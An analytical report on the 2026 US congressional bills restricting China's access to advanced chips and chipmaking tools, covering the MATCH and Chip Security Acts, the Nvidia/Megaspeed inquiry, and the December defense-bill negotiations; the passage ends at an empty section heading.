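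Existing controls have another gap, which resembles chip smuggling. They focus mainly on individual factories, so a Chinese company can buy a machine for an older plant and later move it to a more advanced one. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* reports that lawmakers hope to prevent this by controlling sales to whole companies. The companies it names are the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, the contract manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong, and Huawei.

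The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) sets out two levels of control. The first would ban anyone from selling or servicing certain kinds of machine anywhere in China or the other countries of concern. The ban would cover all DUV immersion machines, some tools for making advanced memory, and anything that already needs a licence. Agencies could add other equipment that China does not make in large numbers at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Existing factories in China would be exempt if their owners are based outside the countries of concern.

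The second level is much stricter and applies to particular facilities: plants that make advanced chips, and any facility that the five companies or Chinese makers of chip equipment own or control, or have ever owned or controlled. Those facilities could not get any item that American export rules cover or could be made to cover. Nobody could service their existing machines either. Servicing includes repairs, software updates, training and remote advice, so machines that China had already bought would gradually become less reliable.

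Allied governments would get a short time to adopt equivalent rules. Counting from the day the bill became law:

1. Within 60 days, Commerce and State would list the machines and facilities concerned, working with the Departments of Energy and Defense.
2. Within 90 days, they would brief Congress on which allies had adopted the controls and what might persuade the others.
3. By day 150, they would have to certify that all allied suppliers had complied, or name those that had not.
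4. For the countries they named, they would have to extend American controls to equipment made there.
5. They could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply. The latest date would therefore be day 240.

MATCH would let the United States claim authority over a Dutch machine based on its components. American export rules usually exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of controlled American content, often up to 25%. Under MATCH, any controlled American content would be enough, as would a chip presumably designed or made with American technology. Nearly every chip in a modern machine fits that description, so ASML could not escape the rule by replacing a few American parts.

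An ally could get the American controls lifted by adopting its own. If the United States later determined that the ally had weakened its controls, it would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days. The act would expire after five years.

### The cost to toolmakers and the pressure on allies

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8, according to *Bolting the door on China's chipmaking machines*, an anonymous website about the bill. The website is a weak source, but the count is consistent with the bill facing more opposition than the committee's other chip measures.

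The opposition is easy to understand. The same website estimates that the three largest American toolmakers risked losing about $19 billion in yearly revenue from China, based on 2025 sales. Allied companies would lose sales too, and their governments would no longer be free to decide whether to restrict those sales. Even a willing government might struggle to draft, debate and adopt new export rules within 150 days.

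Supporters reply that the current arrangement is worse for American companies, because they lose sales to foreign rivals. FDD Action (2026) describes the bill as closing "the allied gap", and the bill's text calls for a "level global playing field". The argument is sound where a Dutch or Japanese company sells a close substitute. It is weaker for an American company that now sells lawfully to a Chinese factory and would lose that customer.

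The bill could also encourage China to develop its own machines faster. Analysts cited on the website expect China to need until about 2030 to copy DUV machines, so MATCH might expire around the time it becomes less useful. Until then, the ban on servicing could have more effect than the ban on sales, since Chinese companies have had years to stockpile equipment.

Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* presents the bill as a way to take decisions away from Commerce, which is mostly right. For instance, Commerce could not give up the ban on DUV machines in a negotiation with Beijing. But officials would still decide which other machines China makes in large numbers and to a comparable standard, and a department that wanted fewer controls could interpret those criteria loosely.

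### Two bills on rented chips

The Remote Access Security Act, sponsored by Republican Michael Lawler, would extend export controls to remote access, so Commerce could require a licence to rent out an advanced chip, much as it does to sell one. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but it was not yet law in mid-November, when BIS used its existing powers to restrict data centers that serve Chinese-owned companies. The new rule made the bill less urgent, but a later administration could withdraw the rule, and a statute would give BIS stronger legal authority if a cloud company challenged the restrictions.

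Licensing rentals is harder than licensing sales because a server builder ships a machine once, while a large cloud company may sign up thousands of customers in a week, most of whom need very little computing power. BIS avoided much of this difficulty in its November rule by setting a high threshold, and any licence requirement under Lawler's bill would need a similar threshold to be workable.

The Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies report to the Commerce Department when they suspect misuse by customers linked to US adversaries. Moolenaar and Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, announced the bill on 26 June 2026, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). The sponsors say that existing law bars cloud companies from giving the government their customers' content or records, so an American provider that suspects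 a customer of working for the Chinese military might break the law by reporting it.

Reporting would be voluntary. Moolenaar said that the bill would "require" cloud companies to protect their products by verifying who their users are, but that does not match the article's description of the bill. A provider that preferred not to know, or that wanted to keep the customer's business, could decline to report. The bill would also do little about a Malaysian-owned data center in Malaysia, since the sponsors were concerned with American cloud companies. It would remove an obstacle for companies that already want to report, but customers who may turn out to be innocent would lose some privacy.

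### Whistleblowers and the August package

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, from Republican Senator Mike Rounds and Democratic Senator Mark Warner, would pay people who report chip smuggling a share of the resulting fines. Large-scale smuggling needs many helpers. In the Super Micro and Gatekeeper cases, prosecutors describe people who repacked servers, changed labels and bought chips under false pretences. Any of them could have exposed the smuggling, including the Gatekeeper purchases inside the United States that a location check would probably have missed.

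Rewards could also attract malicious or useless tips, which BIS would need staff to sort through. Paying only for tips that lead to a fine reduces this problem, but the fine may be hard to collect if the smuggler is in China.

On 11 August, Warner and Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced four more bills that address some practical weaknesses in enforcement. They came too late for the July additions to the defense bill. IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026) summarizes the four bills.

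Under the China AI Power Report Act, the Commerce and State Departments would assess China's chips, factories, data centers and AI models every year for three years, and compare them with those of the United States and its partners. The first report would be due within 180 days. The reports would also cover attempts to evade export controls. Officials might estimate smuggling better than outside researchers can, because they could draw on intelligence and put the secret parts in a classified annex. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its version of the bill by 47 votes to 0 on the same day as AI OVERWATCH.

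A second bill would extend the time limit for bringing civil and criminal export cases from five years to ten. The sponsors argue that investigators often need more than five years to uncover Chinese smuggling operations. The Super Micro charges came within a year of the largest alleged shipments, so the extension would help most with schemes that were better disguised or not investigated at first.

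The ADVERSARIES Act would have BIS review whether the American affiliates of blacklisted foreign companies can buy controlled products that their parents cannot. The concern is realistic, since Benlin Yuan, one of the men charged in the Gatekeeper investigation, ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing technology company. But the bill requires only a review and recommendations, so closing any gap would take another rule or law.

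The BIS STRENGTH Act would let BIS hire up to 25 specialists at a time from outside the civil service, for no more than five years each. That is a small number for an agency that has to police world trade in advanced technology, but it is more than the ten extra employees the Congressional Budget Office estimated the Chip Security Act would require.

### July 2026: three bills and one defense bill

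According to Chow, news reports on Tuesday 14 July said that the AI OVERWATCH, MATCH and Chip Security Acts were about to be added to the Senate's defense bill. By the next day, Banks had announced that AI OVERWATCH was in the bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee had finished its version on 10 June, so the acts were probably part of a package of amendments that leaders were preparing for the Senate floor. GAIN had entered the previous year's bill in the same way.

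The House's amendments from July suggest that it did not add the three bills to its defense bill. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists the amendments with their sponsors and outcomes, and none of the first 262 contains any of the three. AIAIAI.FYI wrote in December that the "House defense bill" contained all three, but it was describing the text that House and Senate leaders had negotiated by then.

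The lead House sponsors had amendments on that list, but on other subjects. Huizenga's concerned missile technology for Australia and Britain. Mast had two, on service members' leave and workloads. Baumgartner wanted $5 million for materials that make munitions more lethal. The most closely related amendment came from Darin LaHood, an original sponsor of both the Chip Security Act and AI OVERWATCH. It would stop the Pentagon from buying certain silicon carbide semiconductors made in China, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), but would not affect what American companies sell there.

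The three additions almost certainly started in the Senate's bill, since Banks's announcement and the July reports both place them in the Senate. House leaders could in principle also have put a chip measure into their bill without a separate vote, because the House Rules Committee replaced the Armed Services Committee's text before the floor debate and its resolution treated the new text as already adopted.

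The Chinese embassy in Washington responded within two days. Its spokesperson Liu Chang acknowledged that the defense bill was a domestic American matter but said China "firmly reject[s]" the insertion of "negative content about China". He told the United States to stop "politicising, weaponising and ideologising" trade and technology, and to respect free trade rules. He also said governments should leave supply chains to markets and businesses. That objection applies most directly to MATCH, which would override the choices of Dutch and Japanese companies as well as American ones.

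The appeal to free trade was not very convincing, since Beijing had itself told Chinese companies not to buy the H20 and to pause their orders for the H200. In the published statement, Liu expressed China's predictable opposition to the package but did not threaten any particular retaliation.

### The House vote of 22 July

The House passed its defense bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212. Williams (2026), in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, describes the vote as largely along party lines. The close vote is almost no evidence that the House was evenly split on the chip bills, which later joined the defense bill.

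House members do not seem to have been voting on the chip bills, and they had other reasons to oppose the defense bill. Bullis (2026) reports in *House passes $1.14 trillion defense policy bill amid Iran war* that Democrats withheld their usual support because of the bill's price and the war in Iran. Field (2026) adds in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that some lawmakers were angry about the dismissal of senior military leaders, which they considered politically motivated.

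Republican leaders also tied the defense bill to the SAVE America Act, the voter-eligibility measure that had featured in their failed resolution of 30 June. Under the July resolution, the House clerk would add the act's text to the end of the defense bill after the House passed the defense bill. Members therefore had no separate vote on attaching the act, and anyone who strongly opposed it had a reason to vote against the whole bill.

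The defense bill had much more support before these disputes peaked. The House Armed Services Committee approved it on 4 June by 44 votes to 12 (Picon and Davidson 2026, *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*). It won 79% of the votes in committee, compared with just over 50% on the House floor seven weeks later.

The committee votes on the chip bills are better evidence of what House members thought of those bills than votes on the defense bill are. A Democrat could have supported all three chip bills in committee and then voted against the defense bill over Iran. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0, AI OVERWATCH 42 to 2 and MATCH 36 to 8. These votes are still imperfect evidence, because committee members may care more about China than their colleagues do, and because voting for a bill that may never become law is an easy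 way to look tough.

After the House vote, if only the Senate's version of the defense bill included the chip bills, House negotiators would have to agree to keep them. GAIN had failed at that stage seven months earlier.

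## July to December 2026: Senate delay, the Nvidia inquiry and the negotiated bill

In July 2026 the Chip Security Act, AI OVERWATCH and MATCH were set to be included in the Senate's defense bill, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved all three by wide margins. For the next four and a half months they seemed to make no progress. Most of the obstacles were in the Senate, where one committee chairman had not said whether he supported them. He endorsed them on 3 December, during a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, and five days later they appeared in the House's final version of the defense bill. But the Senate released a different version within hours, and by the morning of 9 December there was no sign of a vote on either.

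### The Senate never passed its own defense bill

Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's defense bill in the same week that news reports said it included the chip bills. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, reports that they objected to the war in Iran, as did most House Democrats when they voted against the House's version a week later. Chips do not seem to have been an issue.

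The Senate apparently never passed its own defense bill in 2026. In December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) said the final defense bill was based on the version the committee had reported on 16 June and the one the House had passed on 22 July. The June version came a month too early to include the chip bills, and the House had apparently not added them to its version. Banks had announced in July that AI OVERWATCH was in the Senate bill, but it was in an amendment package that apparently never got a vote, so no one was committed to keeping it. GAIN had been in a stronger position a year earlier because the Senate had passed a bill containing it, but negotiators still dropped it.

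House Republicans had attached the SAVE America Act, a voter-eligibility measure, to their defense bill, which made an agreement harder. Senate Republican leaders said they did not have the votes to pass the measure, so the Senate could not pass the House's bill as it stood. But President Trump said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him the measure. The chip bills had to wait for leaders to resolve this unrelated dispute.

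### Tim Scott's silence

The Chip Security Act was before the Senate Banking Committee, chaired by Tim Scott of South Carolina. There is no sign that the committee ever voted on it. Without a vote, the best public evidence of the act's support among senators was its number of sponsors, which was eleven in February 2026.

By custom, Scott also had a say over whether the act went into the defense bill. According to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), he signalled support for the chip bills "for the first time" on 3 December. That was almost nineteen months after Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act and more than four months after the bills' backers tried to add them to the defense bill.

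Scott may have been waiting during that time for the White House, or for the other disputes over the defense bill to settle, rather than opposing the bills. But if negotiators are waiting for a chairman's approval, his silence can delay a measure about as effectively as an objection. Politico also wrote that members of Scott's committee wanted the measures in the year-end package, and its senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, cosponsored the Chip Security Act, so any resistance in the committee was probably not widespread.

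*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) retells a Bloomberg report that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills and that Scott's was the last approval they needed. The article appeared on a small technology site, but its account fits Politico's. It does not date the leaders' agreement, and an agreement reached before November would make the scandal look much less important.

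### Nvidia and AMD appeal to the White House

Nvidia and AMD, meanwhile, were trying to get the provisions removed or weakened. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, summarizes a Politico report of 29 September that both companies had stepped up contacts with the White House and senior Commerce Department officials to get the administration to intervene with lawmakers. Their targets included AI OVERWATCH and proposed changes to the Chip Security Act.

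Jensen Huang was due at the White House on the day of the report to discuss AI with Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson. Johnson mattered to Nvidia because party leaders settle the last disputes over the defense bill. A week earlier, Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had attended a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Before Xi's visit, Warren had written to Trump asking him to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations. Her office also complained that Huang had refused to testify publicly under oath.

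The two companies argued that broad restrictions would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips and deprive American companies of a large market. Mills cites a projection by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI chips will fall from roughly 40% in 2025 to about 8% at the end of 2026, while Huawei will have about half the market. Mills attributes this shift to both American controls and Beijing's efforts to move Chinese companies to domestic suppliers.

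These figures support the companies less than they appear to. Washington loosened its controls in January 2026 by allowing case-by-case sales of the H200, yet Nvidia's projected share still collapsed that year. Much of the loss must therefore be due to Beijing's choices, which a softer American law would not reverse. Some Chinese demand remains, though. In late September, China's industry ministry reportedly asked ByteDance, Alibaba and other companies for their plans to buy the RTX Pro 5500, an Nvidia chip for professional workstations. Beijing seems to want to decide which American chips its companies buy, and when.

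The effect of the lobbying is harder to judge. Nvidia had defeated GAIN in 2025 with open White House support, but in 2026 the White House seems to have taken no public position on the package. The companies were still asking it to step in at the end of September, so it presumably had not yet done so, at least not to their satisfaction.

The administration had reasons both to oppose new controls and to accept them. It had licensed H200 sales and was trying to manage relations with Xi. But Banks presented his version of AI OVERWATCH as Trump's own policy, and on 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on remote access that the law firm Wiley calls "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Having just tightened controls by regulation, the administration would have found it awkward to fight Congress over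 similar ones. Because it stayed silent, Republicans had no endorsement to follow but also faced no threat from it.

### A few weeks after the election

The final texts came out five weeks after the 3 November election. Congress had less than four weeks left, including the holidays, before its bills expired on 3 January, and government funding was due to run out on 11 December. Political Wire's *GOP in Disarray as Defense Bill Deal Unravels* (2026) quotes Politico's description of "a flurry of other major bills" competing for the same days. The Chip Security Act had little realistic chance of passing separately, because it would have needed time on both the House and Senate floors and probably a vote in Scott's committee too.

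The shortage of time also made the defense bill attractive to other lawmakers with unfinished legislation. The House's text runs to more than 4,000 pages. The table of contents in the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) lists nine divisions, which include bills on water projects, forests, intelligence agencies and the State Department. Shepardson and Freifeld report that the bill also contains new aviation safety rules and a ban on Chinese vehicles until at least 2042. The chip bills did not stand out among these additions, and trying to remove them risked reopening other agreements.

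### What lawmakers were investigating

Nvidia had been under pressure over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that had bought large numbers of its chips, since October 2025. That month the New York Times raised questions about whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China.

Huang testified that the relationship lasted from the second half of 2024 until early 2026, so it overlapped with the period when Nvidia had to decide whether to keep selling to Megaspeed. The overlap is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that Huang did anything for the company.

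The main claims have very different levels of support:

| Claim | Source | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang had a relationship with Alice Huang | Huang's testimony | Admitted |
| Alice Huang has links to Chinese intelligence | US officials | Alleged, and China denies it |
| Megaspeed helped divert Nvidia technology to China | Federal indictment | Alleged, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
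| Some Nvidia servers were unaccounted for | Testimony of Nvidia's top lawyer | Acknowledged, but without a number |
| Jensen Huang shared sensitive information | Lawmakers' questions | Denied, with no public finding |
| Jensen Huang knowingly helped diversion | Lawmakers' questions | No public finding |

Prosecutors made their allegation about Megaspeed on 8 December, in the superseding indictment in the Super Micro case. According to The Business Times, the indictment alleges that Megaspeed helped divert AI technology to China. Prosecutors apparently have not charged Megaspeed or accused Nvidia of a crime.

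The congressional inquiry and the chip bills involved many of the same people. Brian Mast, the lead sponsor of AI OVERWATCH, and John Moolenaar, an original sponsor of the Chip Security Act, chair the two House committees that questioned Nvidia's lawyer. Scott chaired the public hearing with Huang and held the last approval the bills needed. According to a Political Wire headline of 3 December, Cotton, the Chip Security Act's Senate sponsor, would push the Nvidia inquiry even if it implicated Trump. These members already wanted stricter controls, so their suspicions about Nvidia are not independent evidence that the controls are needed. But they have also followed chip smuggling for years, so the overlap doesn't make the inquiry unfair.

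### What Nvidia's lawyer said about checking its chips

Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, gave the most useful testimony for the debate over tracking. The two House committees interviewed him behind closed doors on 2 December and released the transcript five days later. ABC News' *Nvidia agreed to ‘non public’ conditions with China to get key technology* (2026), an Associated Press story, summarizes the transcript.

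Teter said that Nvidia began checking on delivered chips in 2025, shortly before the New York Times story. During those checks, the company tried to visit a site in Malaysia, but the Malaysian government blocked the visit. Teter then told colleagues "we need to have a block here" and put Megaspeed on the list of companies Nvidia would not sell to.

Inquisitr reports that Megaspeed was put on the no-sell list in June 2025, which is hard to reconcile with Teter's account, which suggests the checks began shortly before October. Either the checks started several months earlier than that, or one of the dates is wrong. Either way, Nvidia acted later than Super Micro's compliance staff, who had put a hold on Megaspeed by about the end of February, according to prosecutors.

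Lawmakers asked Teter how many servers remained unaccounted for after the checks. He said he could not remember, though he had "felt very pleased" at the time with how well things were matching up. Epoch AI had put the gap at about 50,000 chips. If Nvidia had found a gap anywhere near that size, it would be strange for its top lawyer to have forgotten it, though there may be an innocent explanation.

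The version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee approved in March would accept periodic inspections as a way to verify a chip's location. In Teter's account, Nvidia wanted to inspect a site and a foreign government stopped it. A timed reply from the chips would not have required anyone to enter the building, but the operator would still have had to keep the chips connected, and the government could perhaps have forbidden that too. If nobody can get in and the chips do not respond, the exporter has to decide whether to keep selling. Nvidia decided to stop, though the law does not seem to have required it to.

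Other parts of the transcript drew attention but contained little about smuggling. Nvidia had made what Teter called "non-public" commitments to Chinese regulators in 2020, when it was buying Mellanox, an Israeli maker of networking equipment. One was to keep Mellanox's engineering work in Israel. Teter believed the regulators feared losing access to the technology if it moved to the United States, and said Nvidia had planned to keep the work in Israel anyway. The commitment shows that China had some leverage over Nvidia, but it is not evidence that the company let chips be smuggled.

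Mast and Moolenaar said Teter's explanations had left them with more questions, including whether Nvidia had "maintained basic export control compliance systems". They also asked whether Huang had made Nvidia take improper actions for Megaspeed. They had not answered either question when they released the transcript.

### Huang before Congress

Huang appeared publicly before Scott's committee in the first week of December, a little over two months after Warren's office complained that he would not. The Business Times reports that lawmakers asked whether he had knowingly helped divert chips to China, and that he gave more details of the affair in closed-door testimony. He denied sharing sensitive information, according to Shepardson and Freifeld, and was due to testify again behind closed doors to the House Intelligence Committee on 10 December.

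Huang conceded that some of Nvidia's chips had ended up in China despite the American restrictions, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish digest written by AI from other outlets' reports. The digest is a weak source, but the statement is consistent with what he had told lawmakers, that Nvidia had not developed evidence of diversion by one particular company, Megaspeed. It differs sharply from his claim in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted at all.

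Huang did not change his mind about controls. Techkoll's digest reports that he said China should be able to get earlier generations of the technology so that it stays dependent on American infrastructure. David Sacks had made the same argument against AI OVERWATCH in January. Bernstein's projection is evidence against it, since China was becoming less dependent on Nvidia while such chips were legally available. Huang's position is also compatible with the ban that Congress was preparing, because a rule that stops Blackwell chips but leaves the H200 open to licensing would let China have an earlier generation.

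Huang's position at Nvidia was unsettled. Colette Kress had been interim chief executive in November, and by 9 December an investor had sued the board for rehiring Huang. He had met Trump in person in 2025 to argue against GAIN, but a year later he was spending his time in Washington answering questions about himself.

### Scott approves the bills

Scott gave his approval on Thursday 3 December, before he chaired the hearing, which allowed leaders to add the three bills to the defense bill. He said the door to selling advanced chips to China had to be slammed shut, according to Techkoll's digest.

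Banks called the result the most comprehensive export control legislation in American history. That is an exaggeration, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 established the system these bills would adjust. But Congress had rarely tried to restrict particular chips by statute, and this would be its biggest attempt so far.

### What the House text would do about chips

The House's version came from Mike Rogers of Alabama, and its cover sheet is marked 5:30 p.m. on 8 December. Much of what is publicly known about its chip provisions comes from Shepardson and Freifeld and their interview with Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden. The table compares their account with the earlier bills.

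| Subject | Earlier versions | House text of 8 December |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell-class sales to China | January: banned, with limits fixed for at least 24 months. July: banned for 18 months | Banned for 18 months |
| Less advanced chips | January: 30 days' notice to Congress. July: Commerce must make certifications to Congress | Congress gains some power over exports |
| Tracking exported chips | Commerce must require checks within a year | New requirements for businesses to track chips |
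| Chipmaking machines | Broad bans on sales and servicing | A softened MATCH Act that still covers several important tools |
| Renting chips remotely | Commerce could require licences | Commerce must require licences |

**The Blackwell ban** is closer to Banks's Senate version than to the bill that Mast's committee approved in January. If the ban's 18 months run from the day the bill becomes law, and Trump signs it on 31 December 2026, the ban will end around 30 June 2028, nearly seven months before his term ends. The January version would have ended later, because its 24 months began only after the administration had delivered a strategy to Congress. The Business Times says "at least 18 months", which suggests that somebody could extend the ban, but it does not say who.

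The ban applies to China and other countries of concern but excludes the H200, which the US still licenses case by case. The immediate effect on Nvidia is small because BIS already refuses to let Blackwell chips go to China. But the company would lose the chance that Trump might change his mind and allow those exports before mid-2028.

**Congress's reported "power" over other sales** could mean either the January bill's 30-day wait, which would give Congress time to vote against a sale, or only the certifications in Banks's version. The word "power" fits the 30-day wait better, but the 18-month ban comes from Banks's version, so negotiators may have kept the certifications along with the ban, or combined them with the wait.

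**The tracking requirement** is the least clear part of the bill. Neither Shepardson and Freifeld nor The Business Times reports which methods would count, when the duty would begin, which chips it would cover or whether Commerce could waive it. Both describe a requirement, so the negotiators apparently did not reduce the Chip Security Act to a study.

A draft from late June shows one way they might have delayed it. Huizenga offered the House another version of the act, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which apparently never reached the floor. Under this version, Commerce would first have to identify mechanisms for reliable verification, starting on the day of enactment and in "robust consultation with the public", and then report to Congress. The version approved in March made Commerce require a basic mechanism within a year and put its big study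 afterwards. The June draft made the kind of change industry groups had asked for when they called for a feasibility review before any mandate.

If the December text follows the June draft, exporters will have more time to prepare, and Commerce will have more information when it chooses a method but also more chances to postpone the decision. A one-year delay would matter a good deal, since Epoch AI's median estimates imply that smugglers moved about 500,000 H100 equivalents in 2025 alone.

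**The MATCH Act** became weaker. McGuire said it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical advanced tools that companies can now sell to China. The original would have banned all sales of deep ultraviolet immersion machines, among other things. "Several" tools suggests a shorter list, though it may well include those machines. Techkoll's digest, citing the South China Morning Post, says the bill presses allies to stop servicing equipment in Chinese chip factories, so at least part of the servicing ban seems to have survived. It is unclear from these accounts whether the act would still expire after five years.

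**The remote access clause** is stronger than Michael Lawler's similar Remote Access Security Act, which would only let Commerce require licences for rented chips. According to McGuire, the new text would oblige Commerce to require them. BIS's November rule, issued three weeks earlier, already does this for some data centers, and Commerce might argue that the rule is enough. Under the clause, a later administration could loosen the rule's details but would probably have to keep some kind of licence requirement.

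Several smaller enforcement bills do not appear in these accounts of the text, including the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act (which would reward whistleblowers), the bill to extend the time limit for export cases, the BIS STRENGTH Act and the Cloud Security Act. Leaders probably left them out, although a short provision could easily go unreported in a bill of this length. That would be an odd choice, because the scandal was about how Nvidia's chips might have reached China without anyone noticing, and whistleblower rewards would address that more directly than MATCH would.

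### Two defense bills and no vote

Lawmakers had expected to publish a single text that both chambers would pass within days. Instead, the House and Senate introduced different versions on the evening of 8 December. Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Jack Reed, its senior Democrat, called the Senate version "negotiated language". The House version includes a section on a joint explanatory statement, which normally accompanies a compromise, so its drafters must also have expected an agreement.

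Politico called the split unprecedented and wrote that the bill "appeared to collapse", according to Political Wire. In the early hours of 9 December, it was unclear what had caused the disagreement or how the two chambers would resolve it. The Business Times, in a story published late on 8 December, Washington time, still expected Congress to pass the export controls "in the coming days". Politico's report is later, so it takes precedence.

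The two texts have much in common. For example, neither would rename the Department of Defense the Department of War, although Republicans in both chambers had earlier voted to do so (Cole, 2026, *Competing defense bills emerge*). This suggests negotiators had settled many issues before they disagreed. The chip bills were probably among those issues, since leaders of both chambers had reportedly agreed to include them, but press accounts of the chip provisions describe only the House text.

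On 9 December the position was as follows:

- **House:** The Rules Committee was due to consider the House's text that day, according to Techkoll's digest. There was no sign that the full House had voted on the bill, although it had planned a separate vote that day on the ban on Chinese vehicles.
- **Senate:** There was no sign of a vote.
- **President:** Trump had nothing to sign. None of the House bill's nine divisions carries the name of the SAVE America Act, so his threat to sign no other legislation first could still cause trouble if he meant it.

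Both chambers must pass identical text before 3 January. One can accept the other's bill, or leaders can agree on a third. The chip bills are at some risk until then, because if leaders negotiate again, they can remove a provision without a recorded vote, as they did with GAIN. The funding deadline is another complication, because some people feared that leaders would tie the defense bill to a temporary spending measure.

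### How much did the scandal change?

Shepardson and Freifeld report that the chip measures gained momentum after the revelations about Huang. The Business Times goes further and says criticism of Huang and of Nvidia's compliance pushed lawmakers to back the package. Both are plausible, but they explain the last step in the legislation's progress better than the earlier ones.

Most of the bills' support came before the scandal became public in November, so it could not have been a reaction to the scandal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved all three bills when senators tried to add them to the defense bill in July. The Super Micro charges better explain the Chip Security Act's progress in the House, where the committee voted a week after prosecutors announced the charges in March.

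New evidence on smuggling does not explain Scott's decision nearly as well. The original Super Micro indictment, Epoch AI's estimates and reports of one guilty plea were all public by mid-October, and he had still said nothing. The indictment that mentions Megaspeed came out five days after he endorsed the bills. Evidence on feasibility had not changed much either. Nvidia had released its Fleet Intelligence software in May, and nobody had published a large trial of location checks since. The scandal was by far the most prominent new development in early December.

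Scott spoke in December because negotiators had to finish the defense bill before the end of the year, so he would have had to give an answer around then even without the scandal. News of GAIN's removal had come on 3 December 2025, exactly a year before his endorsement. The deadline doesn't explain why he said yes, but the scandal may well have helped, because a Republican chairman who blocked chip controls just before questioning Huang in public would have seemed to be protecting him.

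Nvidia was also poorly placed to stop him, because its most effective lobbyist had become a witness and anyone who defended the company risked questions about Megaspeed. The White House might have stayed out of the fight anyway, given the direction of its November rule. But it had been willing to oppose a chip bill on Nvidia's behalf in 2025, and doing so again in December 2026 would have hurt it more.

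Evidence about smuggling explains MATCH less well than the rest of the package, because the bill concerns machines made largely by Dutch, Japanese and American companies that have nothing to do with Megaspeed. MATCH still gained momentum along with the other two bills. Lawmakers seem to have treated the inquiry more as a reason to be tougher on China's chip supply in general than as a reason to choose the measures that would have caught Megaspeed.

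## What a tracking mandate would require of the government and chipmakers

Before a tracking mandate could affect exported chips, the Commerce Department would have to write a rule and chipmakers would have to update their software. Someone would then have to investigate each chip that failed a check. Much of this work would fall to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued in 2026 that its investigators already had more cases and leads than they could handle, according to the law firm Torres Trade Law.

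### A year to write the rule

Shepardson and Freifeld mention no deadlines in their account of the tracking requirement in the House's December bill. The latest detailed timetable is in the amendment that Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June, which the US House of Representatives published. If the final law kept that timetable and the president signed it on 31 December 2026, the dates would be:

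| Deadline | Date | What Commerce must do |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 31 December 2026 | Start assessing possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | 29 July 2027 | Tell Congress which mechanisms it plans to propose |
| 270 days | 27 September 2027 | Publish a proposed rule |
| One year | 31 December 2027 | Publish the final rule and start requiring mechanisms |
| Two years | 31 December 2028 | Report on stronger mechanisms, then report again in each of the next three years |

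BIS and exporters would have little time in the last three months of 2027. If BIS gave the public 60 days to comment on the proposal, it would have 35 days left to read the comments, consult other departments and finish the rule. Exporters might have to comply on the day the final rule came out, so they would need to start preparing when the rule was proposed. Rehman points out that Commerce could act before the bill's deadlines and wants the public to press it to do so.

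The amendment requires checks only "to the extent consistent with" the recommendations in Commerce's July report, so the report would limit what the department had to require in December. An administration that disliked the mandate could recommend little more than yearly inspections. It could also use a waiver like the one in the July 2025 draft, though it would have to give Congress a detailed quantitative analysis and 30 days' notice instead of seven.

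BIS might also miss its deadline. After announcing that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it took about 18 months to repeal the rule. The amendment carries over the 2018 export control law's exemption from ordinary administrative procedure, so a company or advocacy group would probably struggle to sue over a missed deadline.

### What the rule would have to settle

The amendment lets Commerce set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, Commerce could demand timed replies from chips in Malaysia but accept periodic certifications from an American cloud company in London. That would focus effort where smuggling is most likely, but smugglers could then look for countries with easier rules.

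The June text does not make clear which companies could certify their own chips. Earlier drafts covered American companies and their subsidiaries, and the June text adds "an entity determined by the Secretary to be reliable". But the clause still requires an American company or its subsidiary to control the chips, so a Malaysian owner might not qualify even if the Secretary found it reliable.

For timed replies, BIS would also have to decide how often to check, how slow a reply may be, and how long an owner has to fix a chip that fails a check. If BIS checked monthly and allowed 30 days for repairs, a smuggler who moved chips just after a check would have nearly two months before anyone had to file a report. The $510 million of servers in the Super Micro case allegedly went to China within a few weeks. Daily checks would cut the delay to about a month, most of it repair time.

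BIS could loosen the limit on slow replies in places far from China to spare lawful chips with poor connections.

Licensed chips in China need a different check. An H200 that a Chinese company bought lawfully is supposed to be in China, so confirming which country it is in cannot show whether it has gone to a barred military laboratory. BIS would have to rely on inspections or on records of who uses the chips.

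### Updating chips and running servers

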